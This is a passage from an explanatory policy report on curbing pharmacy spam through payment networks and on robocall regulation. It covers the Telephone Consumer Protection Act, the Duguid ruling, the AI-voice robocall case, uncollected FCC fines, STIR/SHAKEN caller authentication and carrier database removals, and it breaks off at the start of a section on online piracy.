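But banks also charged more for the risk. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist who worked on all three studies, wrote in a comment below the Krebs on Security article that fees on new pharmacy accounts had roughly doubled. RX-Promotion was already spending 13 percent of its revenue on processing. Another 13 percent, on top of the lost holdbacks, would have exceeded its profit even without fines or lost sales. It could have tried to recover the money by cutting its spammers' commissions, which took 38 percent of revenue, but the spammers could have moved to another programme.

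A test purchase cost the enforcer a few tens of dollars, far less than tracing a spammer. Savage pointed out that the method needs no judge or police officer, because any completed purchase leaves a record of the account that received the money.

By this test, NauNet's large share of spam domains did not make it a chokepoint. Likewise, having a small number of suppliers would not be enough to make advanced AI chips a chokepoint.

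### How sellers adapted

Every complaint began with an undercover purchase, so sellers tried to screen out undercover buyers. Fourteen drug programmes telephoned customers to confirm their orders. Others asked for a scan of a driving licence or, in one case, a prescription. These checks drove away real customers as well. After one programme began to demand photo identification, one of its marketers complained that only about 10 percent of his orders were going through.

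Sellers also lied to the banks about what they were selling. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business, and in 2010 nearly 90 percent of the drug sales that McCoy and colleagues observed had the correct one. By mid-2012 sellers were disguising close to 70 percent as other goods, such as groceries or cosmetics. This kept sales going, but banks often closed a disguised account as soon as they found out, whether or not a brand owner had complained.

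An earlier campaign against online cigarette shops met similar evasion. In March 2005 the major card companies and PayPal agreed with US authorities to stop processing payments for these shops, many of which dodged taxes and sold to minors. *Effectiveness of State and Federal Government Agreements* (Ribisl, Williams and colleagues, 2011) found that the share of shops advertising card or PayPal payment fell from 99.2 to 37.4 percent within a year. Average traffic to the 50 most popular shops showed no trend in the year before the ban, then fell to less than a third of its former level. But the share of shops taking cheques or money orders more than doubled, and so many new shops opened that the total rose by nearly 100 before falling the following year. The traffic figure covers only shops that were popular before the ban, so it leaves out customers who moved to new ones.

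Cutting off payment can't stop spam that has no paying customer. Phishers, for example, never need a merchant account. Political fundraisers take card payments, but no card network forbids their appeals. Sellers of unbranded herbal pills were also harder to reach, because those products are more loosely regulated and often have no trademark to defend.

### Cryptocurrency as another route

Drug and software sellers who lost card processing had already tried Bitcoin by 2012, without success. Savage explained that most American buyers would not use an unfamiliar payment method, and that sales fell to about a tenth when a programme could no longer take cards. He said the exceptions were ransomware victims, who are frightened enough to learn a new method because their computers stay locked until they pay, and people who badly want a drug such as oxycodone.

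Researchers later saw the same reluctance among customers of attack-for-hire services, which knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) describes how researchers reported these services' accounts to PayPal, which froze them. The share of 23 monitored services that could take PayPal on a typical day fell from between 70 and 80 percent to between 10 and 30 percent. Seven closed, and most of the others turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin.

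The database of one large service, vDOS, was later leaked. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, found that the service's revenue peaked at over $42,000 a month just before PayPal acted and then fell to just over $20,000, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. *Undermining Cybercrime*, by the same three researchers, used the same database and found that customers who had paid through regulated services were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. Losing PayPal roughly halved the business, but vDOS went on selling attacks until hackers exposed it and police arrested the people who ran it.

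Cryptocurrency is much better known today, and the trade in illegal medicines is thriving. Illegal online pharmacies supplied Americans with 64 million prescriptions in 2019 and 85 million in 2022, according to Pharmacy Times' *Illegal Online Pharmacies Are Putting Patients at Risk*. In early 2025 the US Trade Representative reported that 96 percent of online pharmacies were breaking the law (Fortune, *US 'notorious markets' report warns of risks from online pharmacies*, 2025).

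Most of these shops still seem to want card payments. *The characteristics and operations of "online pharmacies"* (2024) found that 90 of the 112 pharmacies with visible payment options took Visa or Mastercard, and 20 took less conventional methods such as Bitcoin. *The Dark Prescription* (Chlumecký and Bever, 2025) maps one network of at least 5,000 pharmacy domains that still advertises partly through spam. Its checkout pages accept cards and give a 10 percent discount for cryptocurrency. The sellers in *PharmaLeaks* paid about that much for card processing, so the discount may cost the network little. It may also mean that most buyers would rather not pay in cryptocurrency. But Chlumecký and Bever completed no purchases, and some of the card forms may exist only to steal card numbers.

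Cryptocurrency is more common among sellers who deal with buyers individually. *Tactics Criminals Use to Sell Drugs Online*, from the association of US pharmacy boards (NABP), describes dealers who find customers on social media, move to an encrypted app and typically take payment in cryptocurrency or through a money-transfer app. *Multifactor Quality and Safety Analysis of Semaglutide Products Sold by Online Sellers* (2024) reports on researchers' attempts to buy the weight-loss drug without a prescription. Only two of six sellers could take a card payment immediately. The sellers preferred cryptocurrency and sent instructions for buying Bitcoin, but the researchers managed to pay by PayPal or card. Demand for semaglutide is strong, so its buyers may resemble Savage's oxycodone customers more than the casual shoppers who once clicked on a picture of Viagra.

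## Robocall bans, their definitions and their unpaid fines

Coyne blamed the spam law's weakness partly on Congress's refusal to require consent in advance or let recipients sue. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires advance consent and lets recipients sue for $500 to $1,500 per illegal call, according to the Congressional Research Service. Illegal robocalls still number in the billions every year, so a consent rule and private lawsuits are evidently not enough by themselves.

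### Three laws on unwanted calls

Sales calls to homes were the main reason for the 1991 Act, but the law firm Fox Rothschild (2020) describes other harms. Machines that dialled consecutive numbers tied up the lines of hospitals, police stations and fire stations. Recorded messages filled answering machine tapes, and some recipients had to pay for the calls.

The Act regulates artificial or prerecorded voices separately from autodialers. On a home landline, a caller may not use such a voice without consent, except in an emergency or under an exemption. On a mobile phone, a caller needs consent to use either such a voice or an autodialer. The Congressional Research Service sometimes describes a robocall as requiring both, and concludes that a scammer who clones a relative's voice has not legally made a robocall unless an autodialer placed the call. But the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls*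 (2025) says either one is sufficient, so the voice alone should be enough.

Sales calls require written consent, while informational calls require only a weaker form of consent. People can give written consent without realising how much they have agreed to, for instance by filling in a form on a comparison website that passes their number to many sellers. The FCC adopted a rule that would have required separate consent for each seller, but a federal appeals court struck it down in January 2025, three days before it was due to take effect.

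The National Do Not Call Registry, which opened in 2003, also covers sales calls by live people. Telemarketers must stop calling a number within 31 days after its owner adds it to the list, unless they have written consent from the owner or an existing business relationship with them. Scammers often ignore the list. The registry held more than 258 million numbers at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), and the FTC received 2.6 million complaints that year, most of them about illegal robocalls.

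The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 bans callers from displaying a false number on the recipient's phone (spoofing) only if they intend to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. A doctor who phones a patient from home may therefore display the clinic's number.

In 2019, Congress passed the TRACED Act, which made it easier for the FCC to fine robocallers. Until then, the agency usually had to issue a citation, or formal warning, before it could propose a fine under the robocall provisions, and it had only one year to act. It issued one such citation to Life Corp. in 2003. The FCC can now propose a fine for a first offence and has four years to pursue intentional violations.

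### What counts as an autodialer

In the Act's definition of an autodialer, a comma separates "store or produce telephone numbers to be called" from "using a random or sequential number generator". A sequential generator produces consecutive numbers, such as those ending in 0100, 0101 and 0102, while a random one makes up the digits. Both let a telemarketer call strangers without knowing their numbers, and both could reach a hospital ward or every line in an office.

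Later software called or texted people from stored customer lists without generating any numbers. Whether it counted as an autodialer depended on whether the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" in the legal definition applied to "store" as well as "produce".

A lawsuit over a Facebook security feature settled the question. Facebook sent a text message when someone tried to log in to an account from a new device. Noah Duguid had never had a Facebook account, but he kept getting these messages and could not make them stop. He sued on behalf of himself and others, arguing that Facebook's system stored numbers and texted them automatically. Facebook replied that it did not use a number generator. Federal appeals courts had already disagreed about such systems. LexBlog counts three that treated equipment dialling from a stored list as an autodialer and three that required the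 equipment to generate numbers.

In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Facebook. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion relied first on grammar. When a phrase follows a short list of verbs that share an object, readers normally apply it to all of them, and the comma supported this reading. The narrow reading also fitted the harms that Congress had in mind in 1991, such as blocked emergency lines. Duguid's reading would have made almost every modern mobile phone an autodialer, since they all store and dial numbers.

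Duguid reasonably objected that it is hard to see what storing a number "using" a number generator would mean, and that the narrow reading tied a privacy law to a "senescent technology". At the hearing, Justice Clarence Thomas asked when the Court should call the Act "an ill fit for current technology". The Court answered Duguid that it could not rewrite the Act to keep up with technology and that, as SCOTUSblog quotes it, "Duguid's quarrel is with Congress", which has not changed the definition.

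Duguid's side also predicted a "torrent of robocalls". The Court thought this unlikely because the ban on artificial and prerecorded voices remained, and so far it has been right about voice calls. *Breaking Up via Robocall* (Burkard, 2021) reports that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019. According to the telecoms news site Telecompetitor, the number then stayed between about 50 and 55 billion a year from 2021 to 2025.

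The robocall ban is weaker against text messages, because they have no voice. The FCC has treated texts as calls since 2003, but a federal appeals court held in 2024 that a text from the sandwich chain Subway involved neither an artificial voice nor an autodialer. Nardacci (2024), a judge on the panel, agreed about the voice but thought the system was an autodialer even under the Supreme Court's test.

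Automated texts nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024. CBS News' *Americans are getting 2.5 billion robocalls a month* reports about 7 billion a year in 2021 and 19 billion a year in 2024. The Congressional Research Service gives almost the same numbers per month, so one of the two sources has probably mislabelled the data. CBS News attributes the growth to telemarketers and scammers who switched to texts when the government cracked down on robocalls in 2021. The Supreme Court's decision that year may have encouraged companies that text from customer lists, but it can't explain the fraudulent texts, which are illegal whatever equipment sends them.

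The outdated definition mattered most to businesses that try to obey the law. Home Depot, the software company Salesforce and associations of credit unions and retailers all filed briefs in Duguid's case. Such firms have money to lose and are easy for customers to find and sue. A scammer who already ignores fraud laws gains little from a narrower definition of an autodialer.

### Cloned voices and the New Hampshire call

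The Act's wording on voices has lasted much better. The FCC ruled unanimously in February 2024 that it covers AI-generated voices, so callers who use them generally need consent, and they must identify themselves at the start of the message and give a contact number. State attorneys general and recipients can sue callers who break these rules. That August the FCC proposed that callers also be required to disclose that a voice is AI-generated, as IAPP describes, and a bill in Congress would require this by statute.

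The ruling could not extend the Act to more callers. The consumer group Public Citizen supported it, but warned in *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem* that the voice rule generally does not cover non-commercial calls or nonprofit organisations, and only partly covers election calls, such as the fake Biden call.

Steve Kramer organised the robocall. He was a political consultant who had worked for Dean Phillips, Biden's challenger in the primary. Kramer wrote the script and hired a magician to produce the recording. The call went out on 21 January 2024, two days before the primary, and falsely suggested that anyone who voted would lose the right to vote in November. Reuters reported that Kramer told reporters he had paid $500 to have the calls sent and wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Phillips denounced the calls.

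The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under the 2009 caller ID law, not the new AI ruling. He had chosen to display the phone number of a well-known New Hampshire political operative who had nothing to do with the scheme. He had not placed the calls himself, but according to the law firm Perkins Coie, the FCC considered him so closely involved that he had effectively initiated them. The agency could have fined him on the same grounds if a human impressionist had recorded the message.

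Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls* reported that Kramer had 30 days to pay. On 3 December 2024 the FCC referred the unpaid fine to the Justice Department. Fortune (2024) reported that he also faced more than two dozen state criminal charges. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025.

The FCC had more success with Lingo Telecom, the carrier, which had broken the rules on authenticating caller ID. The FCC initially sought $2 million, WBUR (2024) reported, and settled for $1 million and a promise to verify customers' information more thoroughly. In total, the FCC had sought $8 million over the fake Biden call, and only Lingo, which depended on the FCC's rules to stay in business, agreed to pay anything.

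### How many of the calls are illegal

Most published counts of robocalls come from YouMail, a company that sells a call-blocking app. It extrapolates from the calls its users receive and sorts them into notifications, payment reminders, telemarketing and scams. Notifications and payment reminders are mostly lawful. People usually mean telemarketing and scams when they talk about unwanted robocalls.

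YouMail's robocall counts are rough estimates. Commsrisk, a website about fraud in the phone industry, noticed that YouMail had cut its figure for one October from 5.5 billion to 4.6 billion after discovering that it had counted some calls twice. Commsrisk is more concerned that there are too few independent counts to check YouMail's against.

The table uses YouMail's data. Telecompetitor reported the annual totals, CBS News reported the unwanted calls in 2024 and 2025, and ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported the July data. Other figures come from YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.1 Billion Robocalls in May* (2026).

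| Period | All robocalls per month | Telemarketing and scam calls per month | Share of all robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.40 billion | 2.14 billion | 49% |
| 2025 | 4.38 billion | 2.56 billion (January to September) | about 58% |
| May 2026 | 4.1 billion | 1.92 billion | 47% |
| July 2026 | 4.35 billion | 2.13 billion | 49% |

The table overstates the fall in unwanted calls between 2025 and 2026. In May 2026 YouMail changed how it classifies calls, and the share it counted as unwanted dropped by 13 percentage points in a month. Many legitimate callers had begun to spread their calls over tens of thousands of numbers so that phone companies would not label them as spam. YouMail had treated this as a sign of a scammer, and it now gives it less weight.

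Some telemarketing is lawful too. YouMail describes a health insurance campaign that made well over 30 million calls from more than 3,000 numbers in May 2026. Recipients complained that the callers rang several times a day and ignored requests to stop. YouMail thinks the campaign may still be legal, because recipients may have entered their details on an insurance comparison site.

McIsaac's figure for R Street, 50 billion illegal calls a year, is probably about twice too large, because it is roughly the number of all robocalls, including lawful ones. Telemarketing and scam calls came to about 26 billion in 2024. The number of illegal calls could be somewhat lower, since some people consented to sales calls, or higher, if some reminders went to people who hadn't consented.

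Others have made similar mistakes. The Wall Street Journal, in an article that Fox News carried in part, cited YouMail for a count of nearly 48 billion "unwanted and illegal" robocalls in 2018. Hiya, a rival company, put unwanted calls to mobile phones that year at 26.3 billion. The larger number looks like another count of all robocalls. Megaw (2026), in *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls*, reports 29.6 billion scam calls and texts in 2025. The telemarketing and scam calls in YouMail's data would come to about that many without any texts, so this figure may well include lawful sales calls.

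Even with McIsaac's number corrected to 26 billion calls a year, the ban has failed, because that is about 75 calls for every American. The recent trend is slightly better. The 48.7 billion robocalls of all kinds in the year to July 2026 were the fewest in any 12-month period since September 2022, although July itself was the busiest month in a year. In late October 2026, WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) described unwanted calls as declining.

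Complaints have fallen much further than calls. The FCC received 333,146 complaints in 2018 and 159,804 in 2024. In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* attributes the drop to stronger enforcement. Blocking apps may also have contributed, since they stop many calls before the phone rings, and some people have presumably given up complaining.

### What happened to the fines

Kramer's unpaid fine is typical. According to records that The Wall Street Journal obtained, the FCC ordered people and companies to pay $208.4 million for violating the 1991 Act from 2015 to early 2019, and the government collected $6,790, about one dollar in every 30,000.

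One of the largest fines from that period shows how little this meant to a caller. In 2018 the FCC fined Adrian Abramovich, a Florida telemarketer, $120 million for about 96 million spoofed calls. On paper, each call cost him

$120,000,000 ÷ 96,000,000 = $1.25

At the FCC's collection rate, the expected payment per call was

$1.25 × ($6,790 ÷ $208,400,000) ≈ $0.00004

That comes to about $3,900 for the whole campaign. Under Shavell's deterrence condition, such a fine would deter only a caller who expected to gain less than that amount.

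The calculation applies an average to a single offender and leaves out private lawsuits and the cost of defending a case. But it also assumes that the FCC will impose a fine. In 2024 the agency proposed only one fine under the robocall and caller ID provisions, against Kramer.

Collection has not visibly improved since 2019. The Congressional Research Service reports that the government collected none of the penalties the FCC imposed in 2023. In 2024, the latest year the FCC has reported on, neither it nor the Justice Department collected any penalties under these provisions.

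The FCC cannot sue to collect a fine. It has to refer the case to the Justice Department, which often cannot find the offender or gives other cases priority. The FCC referred nine orders between January 2018 and November 2023, before it referred Kramer's, and the department actively pursued two of those nine.

One of the two concerned Scott Rhodes, whose 4,959 spoofed calls included racist messages aimed at residents of an Iowa town where a local woman had just been murdered. The FCC fined him $9.9 million, or about $2,000 a call, and referred the case to the Department of Justice in March 2021. The department sued later that year and won a judgment for the full amount in March 2024. The Congressional Research Service describes the money as "recovered", but the FCC's record of no collections that year shows that the judgment had not been paid.

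McIsaac blamed a lack of enforcement authority, among other things, and on this he has a point. A Senate bill in the previous Congress would have let the FCC sue for its own fines if the Justice Department did not act within a set time, but it did not become law. The FTC's record suggests how much that power might help, because its robocall and Do Not Call cases go through the courts from the beginning. By 2019 it had collected $121 million in those cases, about 8 percent of the $1.5 billion it had won or sought since 2004. At that rate, Abramovich would have paid nearly $10 million, or 10 cents a call.

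However, few robocallers have $10 million. An FCC spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that many offenders were individuals or small operations that could not pay in full. In January 2024 the Justice Department reached a settlement that included a $10 million penalty against a phone company that had helped transmit billions of illegal robocalls, but the government suspended payment because the company did not have the money. The power to sue would therefore help the FCC mainly against offenders who can pay.

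The FCC identified these offenders, which the FTC had struggled to do with spammers. Many illegal robocalls, perhaps most, come from abroad, but most of the ten unpaid orders name people or companies in the United States. The FCC had jurisdiction over the offenders and a statute that covered their conduct, and it still could not make them pay.

In August 2023, the FCC imposed the largest fine in its history, nearly $300 million, on a group of companies behind more than five billion calls about fake car warranties. *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* (2023) explained that the Justice Department would have to collect the fine, and asked Congress to let the FCC collect such fines itself in future. The calls had already fallen by 99 percent before the fine, because the agency had first allowed and then ordered phone companies to block them. Some of the callers may have moved on to other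 scams, since the total number of robocalls stayed above 50 billion a year.

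## Caller authentication and the duties of phone carriers

Phone companies stopped the car-warranty calls without waiting for anyone to pay a fine. Congress had passed the TRACED Act in 2019, with only four votes against it in the two chambers combined. The Act made robocallers easier to fine and required the FCC to make carriers authenticate caller ID. The FCC now also requires carriers to vet their customers, help trace suspicious calls, describe their anti-robocall measures in a public database and refuse calls from any carrier missing from it.

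Carriers are easier to regulate than callers. A scammer abroad may never face an American court, but the call normally enters the country through an American company, which the FCC calls a gateway provider. The agency can cut that company off from other carriers even if it never collects a fine.

### How a carrier signs a call

Robocallers could display almost any phone number, just as spammers could write anything on an e-mail's "From" line. STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards known by a pair of acronyms, uses digital signatures to combat this kind of deception, much as DKIM does for e-mail. Large carriers had to install it on their internet-based networks by June 2021, and nearly all others by the end of 2023.

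A carrier first needs a certificate that proves who it is. As the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains, an industry body called the Governance Authority sets the conditions for getting one. Its administrator gives each eligible carrier a token, which the carrier exchanges for a certificate at one of 11 approved issuers. Certificates expire, so the carrier has to keep showing that it is eligible.

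When a clinic makes an internet-based call to a patient, its carrier sends the next network a short set-up message identifying the caller and the recipient. The carrier adds a signed statement containing the clinic's number, the carrier's name, a rating of how well the carrier knows the caller, and the location of the public key that verifies the signature. Any carriers in between pass the message and statement along to the patient's carrier, which uses the key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the number on the way.

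There are three ratings, which engineers call attestation levels:

- **A (full):** the carrier knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number.
- **B (partial):** the carrier knows the customer but has not verified the number.
- **C (gateway):** the carrier is passing on a call that it cannot vouch for, such as one from abroad.

The patient's carrier considers the rating when deciding whether to connect the call, label it "spam likely" or block it. The carrier can verify which company signed the call, but not whether that company's rating is accurate.

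### Lost signatures and signed scams

The signed statement is part of an internet set-up message, which older phone networks don't use. If a call crosses an older network anywhere on its route, it loses the signature, even when both the caller and the recipient have internet-based service. The FCC has proposed that carriers sign the unsigned calls they receive from older networks. But a carrier in the middle of the route usually doesn't know the caller, so it could give most of these calls only the lowest rating.

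According to the Congressional Research Service, large carriers had more than 95 percent of the caller authentication system in place by early 2026, but only about 45 percent of all call traffic was "fully signed", meaning it carried an A rating, the highest. The agency attributes the gap to smaller carriers' old equipment, the cost of replacing it, and technical problems with international calls. Because so many lawful calls still arrive without an A rating, a carrier can't simply block every call that lacks one.

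A call with an A rating can still be a scam, because the signature covers the number but not the purpose of the call. A scammer who rents a number from a carrier has a right to use it, and can rent another when people start to block the first.

Carriers can also get the rating wrong. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) reports that Lingo Telecom had not properly checked its customer and attached incorrect ratings to the fake Biden calls, which used a forged number. A careless carrier can therefore make a forged call look more trustworthy than an unsigned one.

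Text messages have no equivalent of caller authentication. The FCC declined to require it for texts because the available methods needed more study, so scammers can avoid the system by texting instead of calling.

Since December 2025, every carrier has also had to take a simpler measure that doesn't depend on signatures, which is to block calls that display certain numbers no genuine caller would use. These include numbers that no carrier has assigned to a customer and lines that only receive calls, such as many bank helplines. This stops some callers from impersonating banks and government agencies, but not those who use working numbers of their own.

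### Tracing a call back

The Congressional Research Service describes how carriers trace suspicious calls. The Industry Traceback Group, which the trade association USTelecom set up in 2015, starts from a complaint or a suspicious calling pattern. It asks the recipient's carrier which company handed over the call, then asks that company the same question, and so on until it reaches the caller's carrier or one that can't or won't answer. Carriers have 24 hours to respond. The caller's carrier must then investigate its customer and stop any illegal calls, if necessary by closing the account.

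Tracing a call is much easier than tracing spam because phone carriers have a standing duty to answer traceback requests. Signatures also help because they identify the carrier that signed the call. But a traceback leads to a carrier, and identifying the caller still depends on whether that carrier knows who its customer is, which it may not if the customer gave a false name.

### Removal from the database

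The FCC opened its Robocall Mitigation Database in April 2021. Carriers file their contact details, say whether they have installed STIR/SHAKEN and describe what else they do to prevent illegal calls. Carriers may accept calls directly only from companies in the database, so a company the FCC removes can no longer send calls into the American network.

In December 2024 the FCC warned 2,411 carriers that their filings were deficient. It removed 185 carriers on 6 August 2025 and about 1,200 more on 25 August. According to FCC (2025), each of the first 185 had appeared in at least one traceback, either for bringing a suspicious call onto the American network or for not responding. The larger group was removed for failing to keep accurate filings, which doesn't prove that any of them carried illegal calls, though some may have. The FCC provisionally reinstated some removed carriers in March 2026.

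In August 2025, state attorneys general sent warning letters to 37 small carriers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday* (2025) reported in December that the FCC had since removed 13 of the companies from its Robocall Mitigation Database, 19 no longer appeared in tracebacks, and at least four had dropped high-risk customers.

These are good results for 37 letters, but the letters may not have caused all of them. By 25 August the FCC had removed seven of the 37 companies, after a process that began the previous year. A company that stops appearing in tracebacks may have cleaned up its traffic, as the attorneys general conclude, or its customers may have moved to another carrier. In late October 2026, more than a year after the letters, the FCC ordered six of the 37 to fix their robocall protections or lose access to the network, according to the Illinois Attorney General's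 *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

### How many carriers comply

Compliance looks poor by the best-known measure. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025), a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, counted what carriers had told the FCC by 28 September 2025. Of 9,242 carriers, 4,084 (44 percent) claimed to have installed the caller authentication system throughout their networks, down from 47 percent a year earlier. Another 1,696 had installed it in part, 2,909 had not installed it, and the status of the remaining 553 was unavailable.

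The 44 percent is a share of companies rather than calls, so a reseller with a few hundred customers counts as much as a national carrier. AT&T's wireless business is among the companies with partial installation. Large carriers could therefore still be signing most of their calls.

The fall from 47 percent may be good news. In January 2025 the FCC approved a $10,000 base penalty for false information in the database, and Murray and colleagues suggest that some companies then corrected inaccurate claims. Two well-known providers, Breezeline and Vyve Broadband, changed their status from "complete" to "no implementation". Both said they did not control the network equipment they would need. A company is unlikely to have removed a working system from its entire network within a year, so at least these two changes look more like corrections. Murray and colleagues also suggest a less encouraging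 explanation, that some carriers merged with companies that didn't comply or added equipment that couldn't sign calls.

### Is call volume a fair test?

The monthly average of unwanted calls rose by a fifth between 2024 and the first nine months of 2025, to slightly more than in 2019, before the TRACED Act. The new duties had not reduced unwanted calls by then.

The increase is weak evidence about the removals' effect, however, because the largest removal took place on 25 August, only about five weeks before the period ended. Later counts are lower, but they are hard to compare with the earlier ones because YouMail changed its method.

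Call volume is also an odd measure of caller authentication, which was meant to stop forged numbers. A scammer who switches from forging numbers to renting them can make just as many calls, but investigators have a better chance of finding the company that provided the service. Nobody publishes a regular count of forged calls that would show how common this switch is. The Congressional Research Service reports that STIR/SHAKEN is credited with an 11 percent fall in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022, but warns that the effect on the total number of calls is hard to isolate. A fall over one year could easily have other causes.

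Financial losses are closer to the harm Congress cared about. Murray and colleagues cite FTC figures showing that losses to scams that began with a phone call rose by 16 percent between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Victims lost an average of $3,690. Losses depend on how convincing the scams are as well as how many people receive them, so authentication may still have stopped some calls. But the increase doesn't support the idea that scammers are making fewer, better-targeted calls that do less damage.

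### Paid to pass calls along

The carrier that serves the recipient of a robocall has much the same reason to block it as mail providers have to block spam. The carrier that serves the caller doesn't, because the robocaller is a paying customer. Carriers in the middle also earn money by passing the calls on. A large carrier might lose a robocaller's business without noticing, but a small one may depend on it for most of its income.

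Robocallers need only one willing carrier, even if all the others turn them away. Transaction Network Services, a company that analyses phone traffic, told the FCC that bad actors look for the least protected places to put their calls on to the network.

A carrier that the FCC removes from its Robocall Mitigation Database can be replaced cheaply. The removed company needs permission to return, but its owners can try to register another one, and a new filing costs $100, according to Orrick's *FCC finalizes rule strengthening Robocall Mitigation Database filing requirements* (2026). The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) raises the possibility that some people already keep "dummy filings" in the database under the names of nonexistent companies, so that a removed carrier can resume under another name.

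The condition that applied to spammers' bank accounts, *n* × *c* > *π*, shows how little removal may then matter. Suppose a small carrier makes $20,000 a month from illegal calls, and that each removal costs it three days' profit and a $100 fee, or about $2,100 in all. To make the business unprofitable, the FCC would have to remove it

$20,000 ÷ $2,100 ≈ 9.5 times a month

The removals of August 2025 came eight months after the FCC's first warning.

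The number of filings in the database has also recovered, from the 9,242 that Murray and colleagues counted after the August removals to over 11,000 in July 2026. Many of the additions may be legitimate, since in February 2026 the FCC reminded companies that resell mobile service that they had to file. But the removals did not leave a small, closed group of approved carriers.

Large intermediate carriers are harder to replace, and in December 2025 the attorneys general turned to four of them: Inteliquent, Bandwidth, Lumen and Peerless. The four had received more than 25,000 traceback notices since 2019. The attorneys general estimated that Inteliquent's network had carried about 1.4 billion calls impersonating the Social Security Administration or the tax authorities over three to four years. A traceback notice shows that a suspicious call crossed a company's network, not that the company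 knew about it, and big networks carry more calls of every kind. Removing a large carrier would cut off many lawful callers, so the FCC can't threaten to do it as credibly as it can with a small reseller. But large carriers have assets and can't easily start again under a new name, so fines and lawsuits are more useful against them than against the robocallers themselves.

### Making carriers pay for bad customers

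In July 2026 the FCC asked whether it should require carriers to provide a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the carrier does not, before they can enter the database. A bill, the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, would require a bond, which works similarly. The National Consumer Law Center and others told the FCC that such guarantees would ensure that registered carriers are "more than hollow shell companies".

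A guarantee deals directly with unpaid fines, because the money is available before the offence. It would also make removal harder to recover from, since the owners would have to persuade a bank to back their next company. However, the FCC expects to draw on the money mainly to collect court-ordered penalties. A carrier would not lose its guarantee just by being removed from the database, so the bank's scrutiny might do more good than the threat of losing the money.

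The main drawback is the burden on honest new carriers. The FCC has asked whether to exempt companies that have operated for three years, but that could also exempt shell companies that someone registered early and left idle. The agency would have to require proof that a company had really been doing business.

Other proposals would make carriers learn more about their customers. Carriers must already take "affirmative, effective measures" to know their customers, but they can choose the measures. In April 2026 the FCC proposed minimum checks, based partly on those banks make when they open an account. Carriers would obtain each customer's name, physical address, government identification number and a second phone number. High-volume callers would also have to explain the purpose of their calls. The FCC proposed to calculate penalties per illegal call, so a carrier's potential fine would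 grow with the traffic it sold. Such a fine should worry a carrier with substantial assets, but it would be no easier to collect from a company without assets than the fines on callers.

An FCC proposal from May 2026 would require carriers to collect and verify information about any carrier that sends them calls, check that it follows the FCC's rules, monitor its traffic and cut it off if it is a likely source of illegal calls. National Law Review's *FCC's KYUP FNPRM Signals a Further Shift Toward Prescriptive Robocall Compliance Obligations* (2026) notes that the present rule concerns only a "high volume" of illegal traffic, while the proposed one would cover all illegal calls. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that carriers would have to block unsigned internet calls at every stage of the route.

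This resembles the pressure on banks that hurt sellers of counterfeit software. A large intermediate carrier that risked a penalty would have a reason to drop a small carrier, whatever name the small carrier was using. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because brand owners could find a seller's bank by making a purchase, but carriers handle enormous numbers of calls and can't know in advance which are illegal.

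The attorneys general of 49 states and territories, in comments filed in November 2026, focused on how carriers get into the database. They want the FCC to verify a carrier's information before listing it, require proof of solvency and make carriers disclose related companies. They also want it to publish the old filings of removed carriers, which could help investigators recognise the same people behind a new name. *Tired of Robocalls?* (Nguyen, 2026) quotes Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, who complained that it is "too easy for a shady phone company to get into the system" and to return after removal. The FCC's own proposal would let its staff hold back suspicious filings, such as those that share an address or phone number with a removed carrier. If that worked, replacing a removed carrier would take longer and cost more than $100.

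### The vote on Chinese carriers

The FCC went further on 19 November 2026, when it barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from obtaining American phone numbers directly, as Mack (2026) reported in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*. *China slams US ban on telecom companies* (2026) quotes the FCC's order, which is meant to keep numbers from "bad actors" responsible for "illegal robocalling campaigns". The agency also cited national security, according to The News International's *China has come forward to voice their concerns after FCC's telecom ban* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the FCC had acted "without any factual basis" and warned that China might take measures of its own.

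The ban will probably do little by itself to reduce robocalls, whatever its value for security. The FCC had pointed out in July that numbers often pass through several layers of resellers, and an internet-based phone company doesn't need direct access to numbers to send calls into the United States. A robocaller who loses one supplier can look for a reseller that checks its customers less carefully.

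## Online piracy: lawsuits, site blocking and licensed streaming

Unlike people who receive spam, who cannot sue under the federal Act, copyright owners can sue anyone who copies their work without permission. They don't have to prove how much they lost. American courts can award $750 to $30,000 for each song, film or book, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Yet people made 185.6 billion visits to pirate websites in 2025, according to *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026) by MUSO, a company that measures piracy and sells anti-piracy services.

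Since the late 1990s, copyright owners have gone after the makers of file-sharing software, its users, tools that break copy protection, internet providers and the pirate sites themselves. The results varied widely by target.

### Napster's index

In the early 1980s film studios tried to hold Sony liable for what people copied on its Betamax video recorder. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony in 1984 because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. Once Sony had sold a recorder, it had no further part in what the owner did with it.

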